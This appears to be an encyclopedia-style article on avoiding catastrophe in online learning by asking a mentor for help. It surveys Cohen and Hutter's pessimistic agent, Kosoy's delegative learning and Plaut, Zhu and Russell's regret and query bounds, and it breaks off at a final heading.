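# Avoiding catastrophe in online learning by asking a mentor for help

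## Why trial and error fails when mistakes are permanent, and the first agents with mentors

Avoiding catastrophe in online learning is a problem in machine learning theory. An agent must act in an unknown environment while it learns how to behave there, and some of its errors cannot be repaired. A catastrophe here is any such error, from a crashed car or a serious medical mistake to a disaster for a whole society. Benjamin Plaut, Hanlin Zhu and Stuart Russell, of the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, began a line of work on the problem in 2024. They propose that the agent ask a mentor for help in unfamiliar situations. A mentor is a supervisor who, on request, shows the action they would take. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter, Vanessa Kosoy and others had already designed learning agents with mentors, and the Berkeley group kept much of that design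 but changed how the agent decides when to ask.

The smallest version of the problem has two doors. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call it "Heaven or Hell" in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. One door leads to high reward forever (Heaven) and the other to low reward forever (Hell). The agent has opened neither and cannot observe any difference between them. Trying a door risks Hell, but the agent can reach Heaven only by trying one.

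Theorists usually describe such a situation as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, and, for each state and action, the probability of each next state. Each step brings a reward, commonly between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state, such as "take the left door". In online learning the agent learns while acting, with no practice period in which rewards don't count. Regret is the gap between the agent's total reward and that of a reference policy over the time horizon of T steps. The reference is normally the best possible policy, but in the Berkeley work it is the mentor's. The standard aim is sublinear regret, which means that total regret grows more slowly than T, so the average regret per step goes to zero.

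Heaven or Hell rules this out. Suppose that, from the second step on, the reward is 1 per step in Heaven and 0 in Hell. An agent that opens the wrong door has a regret of T − 1. If it opens the left door with probability p, its expected regret is (1 − p)(T − 1) when Heaven is on the left and p(T − 1) when Heaven is on the right. These add up to T − 1, so for any p, at least one of them is at least (T − 1)/2. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, gives the same argument for a slightly different pair of environments. In one, the agent gets a reward of 1 per step as long as it keeps choosing action *a*, but choosing action *b* even once reduces all later rewards to 0. The other swaps *a* and *b*. Every algorithm has regret proportional to T in at least one of them.

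### The usual ways out

Most learning theory rules out such traps by assumption. One common assumption is that the agent can reach any state from any other, so a bad step loses only the time it takes to get back. Another is that the environment resets at the end of each "episode", so a mistake in one episode doesn't affect the next. Neither assumption fits a surgical robot or a spacecraft, unless a simulation can capture everything that matters about the real task. A smaller body of work allows for permanent harm but assumes the agent knows in advance either which actions are dangerous or one policy that is entirely safe.

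Another way around the problem is to judge the agent only from its current position. An agent in Hell then counts as a success, because no policy could do better from there. Lattimore and Hutter's asymptotic optimality is such a standard, requiring the agent's expected future reward to approach the best achievable from its current position in every environment that a computer could simulate. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, remark that an agent in a trap is "(finally) acting optimally". They also prove that even this lenient standard is dangerous. If the true environment offers no route to near-perfect reward forever, an asymptotically optimal agent ends up, with probability 1, either destroyed or "incapacitated", by which they mean unable to reach its own destruction.

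The proof supposes that the agent tries some course of action only a finite number of times. There is a computable environment that behaves exactly like the true one until the agent tries once more, then gives the maximum reward forever. The agent has to do well in that environment too, so it can never stop trying that course of action. If each try has at least an ε chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving n tries is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which goes to zero as n grows. One of the three authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and being bothered that he could never find out.

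They propose leaving exploration to a mentor. Their agent, Mentee, normally takes the action with the highest expected reward, but it sometimes defers to the mentor, and is more likely to do so when it expects to learn more from it. In a simple environment with traps and a weak mentor, Mentee outperformed both the mentor and existing asymptotically optimal agents.

The mentor in this design acts instead of the agent, rather than just vetoing bad ideas. Cohen and colleagues chose this because a person may never take some long, strange sequence of dangerous actions by accident, yet may fail to recognise the danger when a machine begins it.

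### The pessimistic agent

Mentee relies on its own best guess whenever it acts alone. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) design an agent that is cautious then too. The agent starts with a countable list of world-models, each a full hypothesis about which observations and rewards follow which actions. A world-model may depend on the entire history, so the environment need not be an MDP. Each model ν has a starting weight w(ν), and the weights add up to 1. After every step, the agent multiplies each weight by the probability that the model gave to what happened, then rescales the weights so they again add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule, and the updated weights form the agent's posterior.

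The agent next ranks the models by weight and collects them from the top until their combined weight exceeds β, a number between 0 and 1. With β at 0.95, Cohen and Hutter call the agent 95% pessimistic. Raising β brings in less likely models, and with them more ways for a plan to go wrong. For each policy the agent finds the lowest value that any model in the collection predicts, and it chooses the policy whose lowest value is highest:

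π = argmax over policies π of [ min over collected models ν of V(π, ν) ]

Here V is the expected reward from the present moment onward, with later rewards discounted.

Such an agent would avoid anything new, so it needs the mentor to show it what is worth doing. It keeps a second set of weights over possible mentor policies and updates them only on steps where the mentor acted. To decide whether to defer, it draws one world-model and one mentor policy at random according to their weights and computes X, the value of following that policy in that world. It compares X with Y, the worst-case value of its own chosen policy, plus a random positive amount Z. If X exceeds Y + Z, the mentor picks the action. The mentor also picks the action whenever Y is zero, meaning every policy open to the agent has a worst case of no reward. Because Z is sometimes tiny, the agent keeps asking for help as long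 as the mentor has even a small advantage, and its requests fade only as that advantage does.

The rule works as hoped in the two-door example. Suppose the agent gives equal weight to "Heaven is on the left" and "Heaven is on the right", Hell gives zero reward, and β is at least one half. Both models enter the collection, so each door has a worst case of zero and the agent asks the mentor. If the mentor opens the door to Heaven, the first reward eliminates the false model. If the mentor opens the other door, the agent is stuck in Hell, however cautious it is afterwards.

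Cohen and Hutter prove two kinds of guarantee. Their safety theorem concerns unprecedented events. For a given event E, with high probability the agent will never, over its whole lifetime, be the one to make E happen for the first time. Either the mentor does it or nobody does. The probability is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c · w(μ)),

where μ is the true environment, w(μ) its starting weight, and c a positive constant that depends on E. The proof uses a "twin" of the true environment, identical to it until E occurs and paying nothing afterwards. Until E happens the two make the same predictions, so no evidence can separate them and the twin's weight stays at c times that of the truth. If β is high enough to keep the twin in the collection, any action that would trigger E has a worst case of zero. The agent then prefers something else or defers.

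The theorem requires that the true environment be on the agent's list, that the list include every world-model within certain limits on computing time and memory, and that a program within suitable limits could recognise E. Nobody has to write E down, which matters because designers cannot list every disaster beforehand. However, β can have to be extremely close to 1. The product c · w(μ) is the twin's starting weight, and if that weight is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires β to be within one hundred-millionth of 1. Cohen and Hutter answer that an opening period of mentor-led steps could make w(μ) quite large. Such a period does not change c, because the twin predicts those steps exactly as well as the true environment does.

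The other guarantee concerns reward and requests. With probability 1, the agent's policy is in the long run at least as valuable as the mentor's, and the probability of deferring goes to zero. This requires the true environment and the mentor's true policy to be on the agent's lists, and every reward the agent receives to exceed some fixed positive amount. The mentor need not be good. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action with reward 1 and an action with reward 1/2. The agent comes to choose the better action more than half the time at any level of pessimism, so it does more than imitate. But the guarantee holds only in the limit. Cohen and Hutter don't show how fast the agent catches up or bound the number of requests it makes by a given step.

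### Delegation with a finite list of hypotheses

Kosoy had obtained explicit rates a year earlier, in a narrower setting. The environment is one of a finite number of MDPs, each with finitely many states and actions, and at each step the agent either acts or delegates to an advisor. The advisor must be "sane", meaning that it never enters a trap and that in every state it has more than some minimum probability of taking an optimal action. (According to *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, an earlier version of the setting required the optimal action to be the advisor's most likely one.) Delegating every step would not guarantee low regret, because an advisor that acts at random counts as sane where nothing is dangerous. The algorithm therefore draws a hypothesis from its posterior, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while, then draws again. It takes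 an action itself only if the advisor might have taken that action under every hypothesis not yet ruled out; otherwise it delegates. With a discount factor γ, the quantity 1/(1 − γ) serves as the time horizon. Regret grows as the 3/4 power of the horizon and the number of delegations as the 1/4 power, so a horizon of 10,000 steps gives regret of order 1,000 and delegations of order 10, before constants. The constants are not small, because the regret bound grows roughly as the 3/2 power of the number of hypotheses.

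In *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* (2019), Maillard, Mann and colleagues let the learner request sample runs of a policy it specifies. In a large class of MDPs with traps, the learner achieves regret of order √T using only about log T steps of these runs.

### From a posterior to a distance

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, keep the mentor and the aim that requests for help taper off over time, but they drop the posterior. Bayesian inference needs a starting list that contains the true environment or a close approximation, and an environment in which a computer can work out the updated weights, at least roughly. A finite list satisfies both needs, but they consider it unrealistic for many real situations. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge the computational problem. They describe their agent as tractable only when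 its set of models is very simple, and offer it as something for practical methods to approximate.

The agent decides whether to ask for help by measuring the distance between situations. It finds the nearest earlier situation in which it asked and the mentor took the action it is now considering. The agent takes the action if that situation is close enough and asks otherwise. This rule assumes local generalization, which means that an action the mentor took in one situation will be nearly as good in a similar one as whatever the mentor would choose there. If a doctor has said that a 3 mm spot on an X-ray is safe to ignore, a 3.1 mm spot of the same density in the same place is probably safe to ignore too. The agent needs no list of possible worlds and never has to see a reward.

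Relying on distance loses an advantage of the pessimistic agent, which can hold back in a situation that looks familiar if some sufficiently likely world-model predicts trouble there. An agent that goes by distance has no such warning and will treat two nearby situations alike even if they differ in danger. Cohen and Hutter had considered letting the agent repeat only what the mentor has done in the same state. They rejected this rule because a complex environment hardly ever presents the same state twice, and because in a changing environment an action that was safe before may not be safe now. Distances deal with the first difficulty, since near matches count. To deal with the second, the model has to include whatever has changed in its description of the present situation, because the mentor's policy is fixed and depends only on that situation. Plaut and colleagues leave the choice of method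 open, writing of Bayesian methods that "it seems premature to abandon those ideas entirely".

Both Berkeley papers cite Cohen's earlier work and acknowledge discussions with him. In the later one, Plaut and colleagues also criticise that work. They class the reward guarantees of both Cohen papers among those that measure performance relative to errors already made, a standard that an agent in Hell can meet. This is correct for the 2020 pessimism paper. Cohen and Hutter compare the value of the agent's policy with the value of the mentor's policy, both given the agent's own history. An agent that opened the wrong door on its first step would satisfy the comparison from then on, because the mentor could do no better from inside Hell.

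The criticism does not apply to the safety theorem, which covers the agent's whole lifetime. If opening the door to Hell is the kind of event the theorem covers, and the mentor never opens it, a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never will either. The two guarantees together are therefore stronger than the reward guarantee alone, but they do not limit how much reward the agent loses over T steps compared with a mentor who started from the same place and acted independently. Cohen and Hutter say that regret bounds are impossible in general environments because of traps. However, Kosoy proved one for finitely many hypotheses and states, and Plaut and colleagues later proved one for infinitely many states, which requires local generalization and limits on how complicated the mentor's policy can be.

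## The proofs about catastrophe alone

The Berkeley group first studied an agent that only has to avoid catastrophe. They published this work as *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2025. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, published in the Journal of Machine Learning Research (JMLR) in 2026, generalizes the result as a step toward a theorem about reward.

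In the model of Plaut and colleagues, the agent observes an input at each step, a list of n numbers describing its situation. It then either takes one of a finite set of actions or queries the mentor and takes the action the mentor shows it. Each action's payoff is the probability that no catastrophe happens on that step, given that none has happened before. The agent tries to maximize the product of the payoffs over all T steps, which is its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe.

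The agent never observes a payoff, because in the real world people find out whether an accident happened, not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers. An imaginary adversary picks the inputs and can react to everything the agent has done. The payoffs can change from step to step, but the mentor's policy stays the same.

Regret in this model is a difference of logarithms:

R = log(product of the mentor's payoffs) − log(product of the agent's payoffs)

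The mentor's payoffs here are those it would get on the inputs the agent receives. If the regret is R, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is e^(−R) times the mentor's, so a regret of 0.7 makes the agent's chance about half the mentor's. The difference between the two probabilities would be too easy a test, because if the mentor's own chance of avoiding catastrophe went to zero over a long horizon, the difference would also go to zero, however badly the agent behaved.

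Sublinear regret, the usual aim, is far too weak here. If total regret over T steps is √T, then over a million steps it averages only 0.001 per step, but the total is 1,000, and the agent's chance of survival is e^(−1000) times the mentor's. Total regret has to go to zero as T grows, a property Plaut and colleagues call subconstant regret.

The total goes to zero as the horizon T grows, not as time passes. An agent cannot undo a risk it has taken by acting for longer, but it knows T in advance and is more careful from the first step when T is larger. Plaut and colleagues write that the need to know T can be removed with the standard "doubling trick", in which the agent plans for a short horizon, then for one twice as long, and so on. But for subconstant regret, the risk from the first short stretches never shrinks, so the bounds add up to a constant instead of going to zero.

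### Local generalization as an inequality

Write π for the mentor's policy and μ for the payoff. Local generalization requires a constant L such that, for any two inputs x and x′ and at every step,

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the inputs. Both payoffs are for the same situation, x. The first is for the mentor's own action there, and the second is for the action the mentor would take in x′.

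For the 3 mm and 3.1 mm spots on an X-ray, with distance in millimetres and L = 0.001, ignoring the larger spot lowers the chance of avoiding disaster by at most 0.0001 compared with doing what the doctor would do. If the danger jumps just above 3 mm, the inequality fails for this way of measuring, and a better description of the two spots would put them far apart. The agent only needs to be able to find the distance to the nearest relevant earlier case, which is itself demanding. It doesn't have to know the better description or L.

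When the mentor always picks the best action, local generalization follows from the more familiar assumption that each action's payoff changes by at most L per unit of distance. It holds with the constant 2L.

### Why this is not enough

Local generalization limits the cost of a single error, but small errors add up. Plaut and colleagues prove that for any algorithm whose queries grow more slowly than T, there are environments in which its regret grows without limit. In the worst case the regret is at least of order

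L · √(T / (Q + 1))

where Q is the expected number of queries.

The hard environment has two actions, and every input is a random number between 0 and 1. This interval is divided into f equal sections, and a coin toss for each section decides which action is right there. The right action always has a payoff of 1. The wrong action's payoff is 1 at the edges of the section and falls linearly to 1 − L/(2f) in the middle, for an average of 1 − L/(4f). Since neither action does harm at the edges, the right action can switch from one section to the next without violating local generalization. A query in one section therefore gives no information about which action is right in any other.

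In a section it has never asked about, the agent can only guess, and it guesses wrong half the time. If it has asked about very few sections, it takes about T/2 wrong actions. Each adds L/(4f) to its regret on average, so its total regret is about LT/(8f).

The number of sections, f, must be large enough that the queries miss most of them, but more sections make each error less harmful. With f = T, the estimate is only L/8, no matter how long the agent acts. Plaut and colleagues choose f = √(QT), which lies between the number of queries, Q, and the number of steps, T.

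Suppose L = 1, T = 1,000,000 and the agent makes 1,000 queries. Then f is about 31,600 and the estimated regret is about 3.95. The mentor is perfectly safe, but the agent has about a 2% chance of surviving. With T = 100,000,000 and 10,000 queries, the estimated regret rises to 12.5 and the chance of survival falls to about four in a million.

These figures come from the informal estimate. The formal proof loses constant factors, so for the first set of numbers it guarantees a regret of only about 0.24, with a probability of at least 86%. But other choices of f do more damage than f = √(QT). With 2,000 sections, an agent that queried half of them would still take about 250,000 wrong actions, each adding an average of 1/8,000 to the regret, for a total of about 31.

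As a corollary, even with a mentor who never causes catastrophe, any algorithm with sublinear queries has a worst-case chance of survival that goes to zero as the time horizon T grows. The worst-case environment changes with T. In an environment with a fixed number of sections, an agent could query the mentor once in each section and be safe from then on, but the proof adds sections as T grows, which makes the mentor's policy more complicated.

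If local generalization failed, even a simple mentor policy would not protect the agent. Suppose the mentor takes action 1 in one of the 31,600 sections and action 0 everywhere else, and any departure from the mentor's choice is immediately fatal. An agent that makes a thousand queries has at most about a 3% chance of finding that one section, and about 32 of the million inputs fall inside it. An agent that hasn't found it will almost certainly take action 0 inside it or action 1 somewhere else. Plaut and colleagues use this construction to prove that the problem cannot be solved without local generalization or some substitute for it.

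### Which policies an agent can learn

To get a positive result, the paper assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. Learning theory has two standard measures of how simple a class is when its policies choose between two actions.

The VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension of a policy class is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class contains every combination of actions. The hard environment with f sections has a VC dimension of f, because the coin tosses can produce any combination. A threshold policy takes action 0 below some cut-off and action 1 above it. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) gives the VC dimension of thresholds as 1. A single input can get either action, but no threshold assigns 1 to the smaller of two inputs and 0 to the larger.

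The Littlestone dimension of a policy class is the number of mistakes that an adversary can force on even the best learner. The adversary presents inputs one at a time, the learner predicts the right action for each, and the adversary then reveals it. The adversary's answers must always fit at least one policy in the class. According to *When Is Inductive Inference Possible?* (2023), no algorithm can guarantee fewer mistakes than this dimension, and Littlestone's own algorithm never makes more. *Inapproximability of VC Dimension and Littlestone's Dimension* (2017) notes that the Littlestone dimension is at least the VC dimension and at most the logarithm (base 2) of the number of policies. A learner can stay within this upper limit by following the majority of the policies that still fit the answers, since every mistake then eliminates at least half of them, and with two policies it makes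 at most one mistake.

The Littlestone dimension of thresholds is infinite, as *The Dimension of Self-Directed Learning* (2024) explains. The adversary presents the midpoint of the interval and declares the learner's prediction wrong, whatever it was. This restricts the cut-off to one half of the interval, so the adversary presents the midpoint of that half next, and can continue this way forever.

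This adversary needs to place each input very precisely. An adversary restricted to "smooth" inputs cannot do that, because it chooses only a probability distribution for the next input, and no region may have more than 1/σ times its probability under a uniform distribution, where σ is a number between 0 and 1. With σ = 0.01, a region that makes up a thousandth of the space can have a probability of at most 10%. *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries* (Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty, 2021) proved that a finite VC dimension is enough for online learning with smooth inputs, even if the adversary reacts to the learner.

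Plaut and colleagues assume either a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension with smooth inputs. In their conference slides, they describe these conditions as "exactly what makes standard online learning tractable". The same conditions are enough to avoid catastrophe when combined with a mentor and local generalization.

### The algorithm

The agent combines an ordinary learner with a memory of past cases. At each step:

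1. The learner proposes an action.
2. With a small fixed probability k/T, the agent queries the mentor, whatever the input, and passes the answer to the learner.
3. The agent applies the distance check. If its memory holds no case within a distance ε in which the mentor took the proposed action, it queries the mentor, takes the mentor's action and stores the case. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.

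The learner in the ICML paper is a version of Hedge, a standard algorithm that gives each policy a weight, draws a policy at random according to the weights and follows it. After a random query, it reduces the weight of every policy that disagreed with the mentor. If the policy class is infinite, Hedge runs on a finite set of policies that approximates it. Russo, Celli and colleagues had already analysed Hedge with this kind of random feedback in *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (2024). They stated their result for an adversary that fixes everything in advance. Plaut and colleagues argue that it also holds for an adversary that reacts to the learner, because each decision to query at random is independent of the past.

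The JMLR paper replaces Hedge with any suitable learner, using two "reductions", which are methods for turning a solution to one problem into a solution to another. The first reduction starts with a learner that normally sees the right action after every step and makes at most R(k) mistakes in k steps. The agent queries at random, k times on average, and shows the learner the right action only after those queries. The learner's choice can't depend on whether a query will follow, so the queried steps are a fair sample of all the steps. If the learner makes at most R(k) mistakes on the sample, it makes at most (T/k) · R(k) on average over all T steps. The second reduction adds the memory and the distance check.

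The regret bound then takes only a few lines. If the learner proposes the mentor's action, the agent loses nothing. If it proposes a different action and the memory contains no similar case to support it, the agent asks and again loses nothing. The agent can lose only if it takes a wrong action that the mentor took in a case within distance ε, and by local generalization this costs at most Lε. If M is the expected number of mistaken proposals, the summed loss in payoff is at most

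M · L · ε

For the logarithmic regret, the bound also has to be divided by the smallest possible payoff.

Limiting queries is harder. The agent makes k random queries on average. At most M others happen when the learner has proposed the wrong action. The rest happen when the proposal was right but the memory held no nearby case to support it. Among these, any two inputs where the mentor took the same action must be more than ε apart, because otherwise the earlier case would have supported the later proposal and the agent would not have asked. A bounded region can hold only about (D/ε)ⁿ points that far apart, where D is the largest distance between any two inputs. The simpler claim that all the distance queries are more than ε apart is false, as Plaut and colleagues point out, because after a wrong proposal the agent may ask right next to an old case if the mentor's action there was different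 from the proposed one.

### The bounds, with numbers

The table gives both papers' bounds without constant factors. Here d is the VC or Littlestone dimension, and μ₀ is the smallest possible payoff (of the mentor in the ICML paper and of any action in the JMLR paper). When the Littlestone dimension is finite, the terms in σ disappear.

| | ICML 2025 | JMLR 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total regret | (dL / (σμ₀)) · T^(−1/(2n+1)) · log T | (L / μ₀) · T^(−1/(2n+2)) · (d log T + 1/σ) |
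| Queries | T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) · ((d/σ) log T + Dⁿ) | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) · (d + 1/σ + Dⁿ) |
| Powers of T for n = 1 | regret −1/3, queries 5/6 | regret −1/4, queries 3/4 |

Regret goes to zero in both columns, and the number of queries grows more slowly than T. Both papers state these bounds for two actions. With more than two actions, the agent runs one copy of the algorithm per action, and each copy learns whether the mentor would take that action. The bounds then grow in proportion to the number of actions.

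Suppose the algorithm in the JMLR version has two candidate policies, inputs between 0 and 1, L = 1 and T = 1,000,000. The paper sets k to T^(3/4), or about 31,600, so the agent makes a random query on about 3.2% of steps. The distance threshold ε is T^(−1/2), or 0.001. One revealed mistake is enough to identify the mentor's policy, but until then the agent may keep following the wrong one. On average, the policies disagree on about 32 steps before the agent makes a random query on such a step, so the expected number of mistakes is at most about 32. Each mistake adds at most 0.001 to the risk of catastrophe, so the agent's risk is at most about 3.2 percentage points higher than the mentor's.

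The agent makes about 31,600 random queries, at most 32 queries after wrong proposals, and at most 1,000 queries per action because of distance. With two actions, the total is about 34,000. These figures come from the individual steps of the proof, so they include all constants.

Both parts of the algorithm are necessary for this. With the distance check alone, the agent could be wrong at every step, and a million errors at 0.001 each would allow a total loss of 1,000. The learner alone would make only about 32 errors, but any of them could be fatal. A simple class of policies is equally necessary. If the agent made 34,000 queries in the hard environment with 68,000 sections, its chance of survival would be about 40% by the informal estimate.

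With a horizon of 100 million steps, the bound on the added risk and the rate of random queries both fall to 1%. The risk bound grows in proportion to the Littlestone dimension, which measures the richness of the policy class. With a dimension of 10 and a million steps, the same settings allow about 316 mistakes and an added risk of up to 32%.

In one dimension, the JMLR algorithm asks for help less often than the ICML version, but its regret falls more slowly as T grows. When both make the same number of random queries, the JMLR analysis allows fewer mistakes. At a query rate of 3.2% with two candidate policies, it allows 32, compared with about 690 in the ICML analysis, because the number of mistakes grows as T/k in the JMLR analysis and as (T/k)² in the ICML analysis.

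Neither algorithm is practical as it stands. In the smooth case, the JMLR version keeps a weight for each policy in a set of up to (41T)^d policies. For a million steps, that is up to 41 million policies if d = 1 and about 1.7 × 10¹⁵ if d = 2. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use and suggest that known methods for avoiding such sets might help.

### The case left open

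The theorems do not cover a class with finite VC dimension and infinite Littlestone dimension when the adversary can choose each input exactly. Plaut and colleagues leave this case open, but they show that at least some of these classes are manageable, including thresholds, which the agent handles with a different algorithm.

The agent divides the line into short intervals and queries once in each interval it visits. It repeats the mentor's answer there until it has used the interval a set number of times, then splits the interval in half and queries again in each half as needed. It can make mistakes only in an interval that contains the cut-off. An adversary can keep causing mistakes by choosing inputs near the cut-off, but this also forces more splits, and each split halves the largest loss a mistake can cause, so the total loss stays small. With L = 1, a million steps and initial intervals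 of length 1/31,600, the total loss is at most 0.004, and the agent makes at most about 158,000 queries. So some classes that are impossible to learn in the standard setting are learnable here, where a mistake close to a known case causes little loss.

A similar question is open for learners that may abstain from predicting on a stream where an adversary has mixed its own inputs with ordinary ones. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) proves that a finite VC dimension d is enough against an adversary that cannot react to the learner, with errors growing roughly as d²T^(3/4) over T rounds. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (2026) improves this to d log T if the learner knows the distribution of the ordinary inputs. For adversaries that do react, both papers assume an extra condition on the class, and neither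 settles whether a finite VC dimension is enough without it. An answer would not settle the question here, because that setting has no mentor who protects the learner and does not assume local generalization.

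## The proofs about reward, and what they assume

An agent can avoid catastrophe without earning reward, like a delivery robot that never leaves its depot. Plaut and colleagues ended the ICML paper with an open problem, which was whether an algorithm can keep both its regret and its number of queries sublinear when the agent has only one attempt in an MDP and cannot undo some of its actions. In the JMLR paper, they prove that the same algorithm that avoids catastrophe can do this without changes, given local generalization and a policy class that is simple enough to learn.

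### Two separate paths

The catastrophe model scores the mentor on the inputs that the agent receives. This would be too lenient for reward, because an agent in Hell could meet the standard by doing as well as the mentor would there. The JMLR paper instead starts the agent and the mentor from the same state and lets each act separately for T steps. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent goes to Hell, the agent's regret grows with every later step.

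The adversary has less freedom than before, because it must fix the mentor's policy, the starting conditions and the transition probabilities in advance. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent never uses them.

Local generalization now concerns what happens next. Write P(s, a, X) for the probability that action a in state s leads to a state in the set X. There must be a constant L such that, for all states s and s′ and every set X,

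|P(s, π(s), X) − P(s, π(s′), X)| ≤ L · ‖s − s′‖

Suppose the door the mentor would pick leads to Heaven and the other leads to Hell. For any state s′ where the mentor would pick the other door, the left side of the inequality can be as large as 1, so s′ must be at least 1/L away from the starting state. The agent's memory is empty on the first step, so it has to ask the mentor and therefore takes the door to Heaven.

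### From catastrophe to reward

The proof splits regret into two parts by adding and subtracting one quantity, the reward that the mentor's actions would earn in the states the agent visits:

state-based regret = (mentor's reward on its own path) − (reward for the mentor's actions in the agent's states)

action-based regret = (reward for the mentor's actions in the agent's states) − (agent's reward)

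A driver who takes a wrong turn and then drives perfectly through an hour of traffic has almost no action-based regret, because nearly all of the loss comes from being in worse states.

The catastrophe guarantee bounds both parts because it holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization, even one unrelated to real catastrophes. The agent never sees payoffs, so they cannot affect what it does, and a single run has to satisfy the bound for all of these functions at once. The bound, R, limits the expected sum, over all steps, of the gap between the payoffs of the mentor's action and the agent's action in the same state.

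For state-based regret, an action's payoff is the probability that the next state falls in a set of states, which can be any set and can differ at each step. Local generalization for transitions makes this payoff admissible. The guarantee then means that the agent's actions, compared with the mentor's, lower the chances of reaching those sets by at most R in total. The robot in the depot does not meet this bound, because if the set is "outside the depot", the mentor's actions have a high payoff and the robot's have none.

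The agent's probability of being in a given set of states can differ from the mentor's because it already differed one step earlier or because the agent's latest action differed from the mentor's. An existing difference cannot grow if both follow the mentor's policy, and the differences introduced by the agent's actions add up to at most R. The two probabilities are therefore within R of each other at every step. Since the reward for a step is at most 1, being in worse states lowers the agent's expected reward by at most R per step, or TR in total.

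For action-based regret, the proof uses the reward itself as the payoff. If the reward satisfies local generalization, action-based regret is at most R, so total regret is at most (T + 1)R. Without that condition, a wrong action can reduce the reward by up to 1, so action-based regret is at most the expected number of wrong actions.

The example with two candidate policies had a million steps, at most about 32 wrong proposals and a catastrophe bound of 0.032. State-based regret is then at most about 32,000, and action-based regret adds at most 32. If the mentor earns the maximum of 1,000,000, the agent earns at least about 968,000 on average. A direct count also gives an expected loss of at most about 32,000, because each of the 32 wrong actions has at most a 0.001 chance of taking the agent somewhere that the mentor's action would not have, and the agent then loses at most a million in reward.

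In general, regret is at most of order

L · T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) · (d log T + 1/σ)

and the bound on queries is the same as for catastrophe alone. With n = 1, both grow roughly as T^(3/4). To the knowledge of Plaut and colleagues, this is the first such guarantee for MDPs with irreversible actions and infinitely many states. The step from catastrophe to reward works for any algorithm whose summed loss in payoff is subconstant, so a better bound on catastrophe would also give a better bound on reward.

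### The number of dimensions

The query rate falls roughly as T^(−1/(2n+2)), where n is how many numbers describe a state. Ignoring constants, reaching a query rate of 1% takes 100^(2n+2) steps, which is 10⁸ for n = 1 and 10⁴⁴ for n = 10. A machine running at a billion steps per second since the Big Bang would have completed fewer than 10²⁷. If n were 10 in the two-policy example, the agent would make random queries on about 53% of its million steps, and the bound on lost reward would also be about 53%.

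The exponent comes from how many earlier cases the agent needs to have one near every part of an n-dimensional space. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are "only barely sublinear" when n is large. They point out that Ortner and Ryabko's 2012 bound for infinite-state MDPs has the same exponent, even though it assumes the agent can recover from any error. Irreversibility is therefore not the source of the problem. They suggest giving the agent recorded cases at the start so it doesn't have to cover the whole space with queries.

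Kosoy assumed a finite number of states, as did Maillard and colleagues. This assumption removes the exponential dependence on n, but their regret bounds grow in proportion to the number of states. An n-dimensional grid with ten positions per dimension has ten billion states when n = 10.

### Measuring familiarity

The agent must also measure distances between situations perfectly, though it doesn't need to know the right description of each one. Plaut and colleagues compare this to a perfect detector of out-of-distribution (OOD) situations, meaning those unlike anything the agent has learned from. They describe building such a detector as a major open problem. Several standard detectors did poorly in the group's experiments with video games.

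The proof shows how much risk a faulty detector could add. In the two-policy example, if the detector measured distances as ten times too small, the agent could rely on cases up to 0.01 away, and the bound on added risk would rise from 0.032 to 0.32. A detector that was right 99% of the time could also allow about 0.32 of additional risk, because if it let through 1% of the 32 wrong proposals from arbitrarily far away, each of those could be fatal. If the detector measured distances as too large, the agent would only ask the mentor for help more often.

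In his 2026 research agenda, *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut calls it an open question whether existing detectors measure a suitable kind of distance. He also notes that assumptions of this kind work poorly for close calls. Two cars that pass within inches of each other are in nearly the same situation as two cars that collide, but only the collision is irreparable. A description that put the two situations far apart would solve the problem in theory, but such a description would still have to be found.

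### What else the agent must know

The learner needs a known class of policies that contains the mentor's exact policy. Suppose the closest policy in the class differs from the mentor's on 0.1% of steps. Over a million steps, a learner that follows it makes about 1,000 wrong proposals. Each adds 0.001 to the bound on added risk, so the bound reaches 1 and guarantees nothing.

If the class has a finite VC dimension but an infinite Littlestone dimension, the smoothness condition must hold too. In an MDP, this condition restricts the environment because it applies to the probabilities of each next state. A deterministic environment can satisfy it only if the agent can reach at most 1/σ states, and the regret bound contains a term proportional to 1/σ.

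The proofs also assume that the agent observes the whole state. Suppose a doctor knows that one of two patients has an allergy, but the agent does not. The patients look identical to the agent but need different drugs, so local generalization fails even at a distance of zero. Plaut and colleagues call full observation and a known policy class "standard yet limiting" assumptions and leave relaxing them to future work.

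The proofs also assume that the agent knows T in advance. As before, the doubling trick doesn't remove this assumption, because a mistake in the first short stretches can eliminate all of the agent's later reward. The resulting regret bound is therefore proportional to T.

The most obvious practical obstacle is computation, because the version of the algorithm for smooth environments has to go through every policy in an enormous set at each step.

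### The mentor

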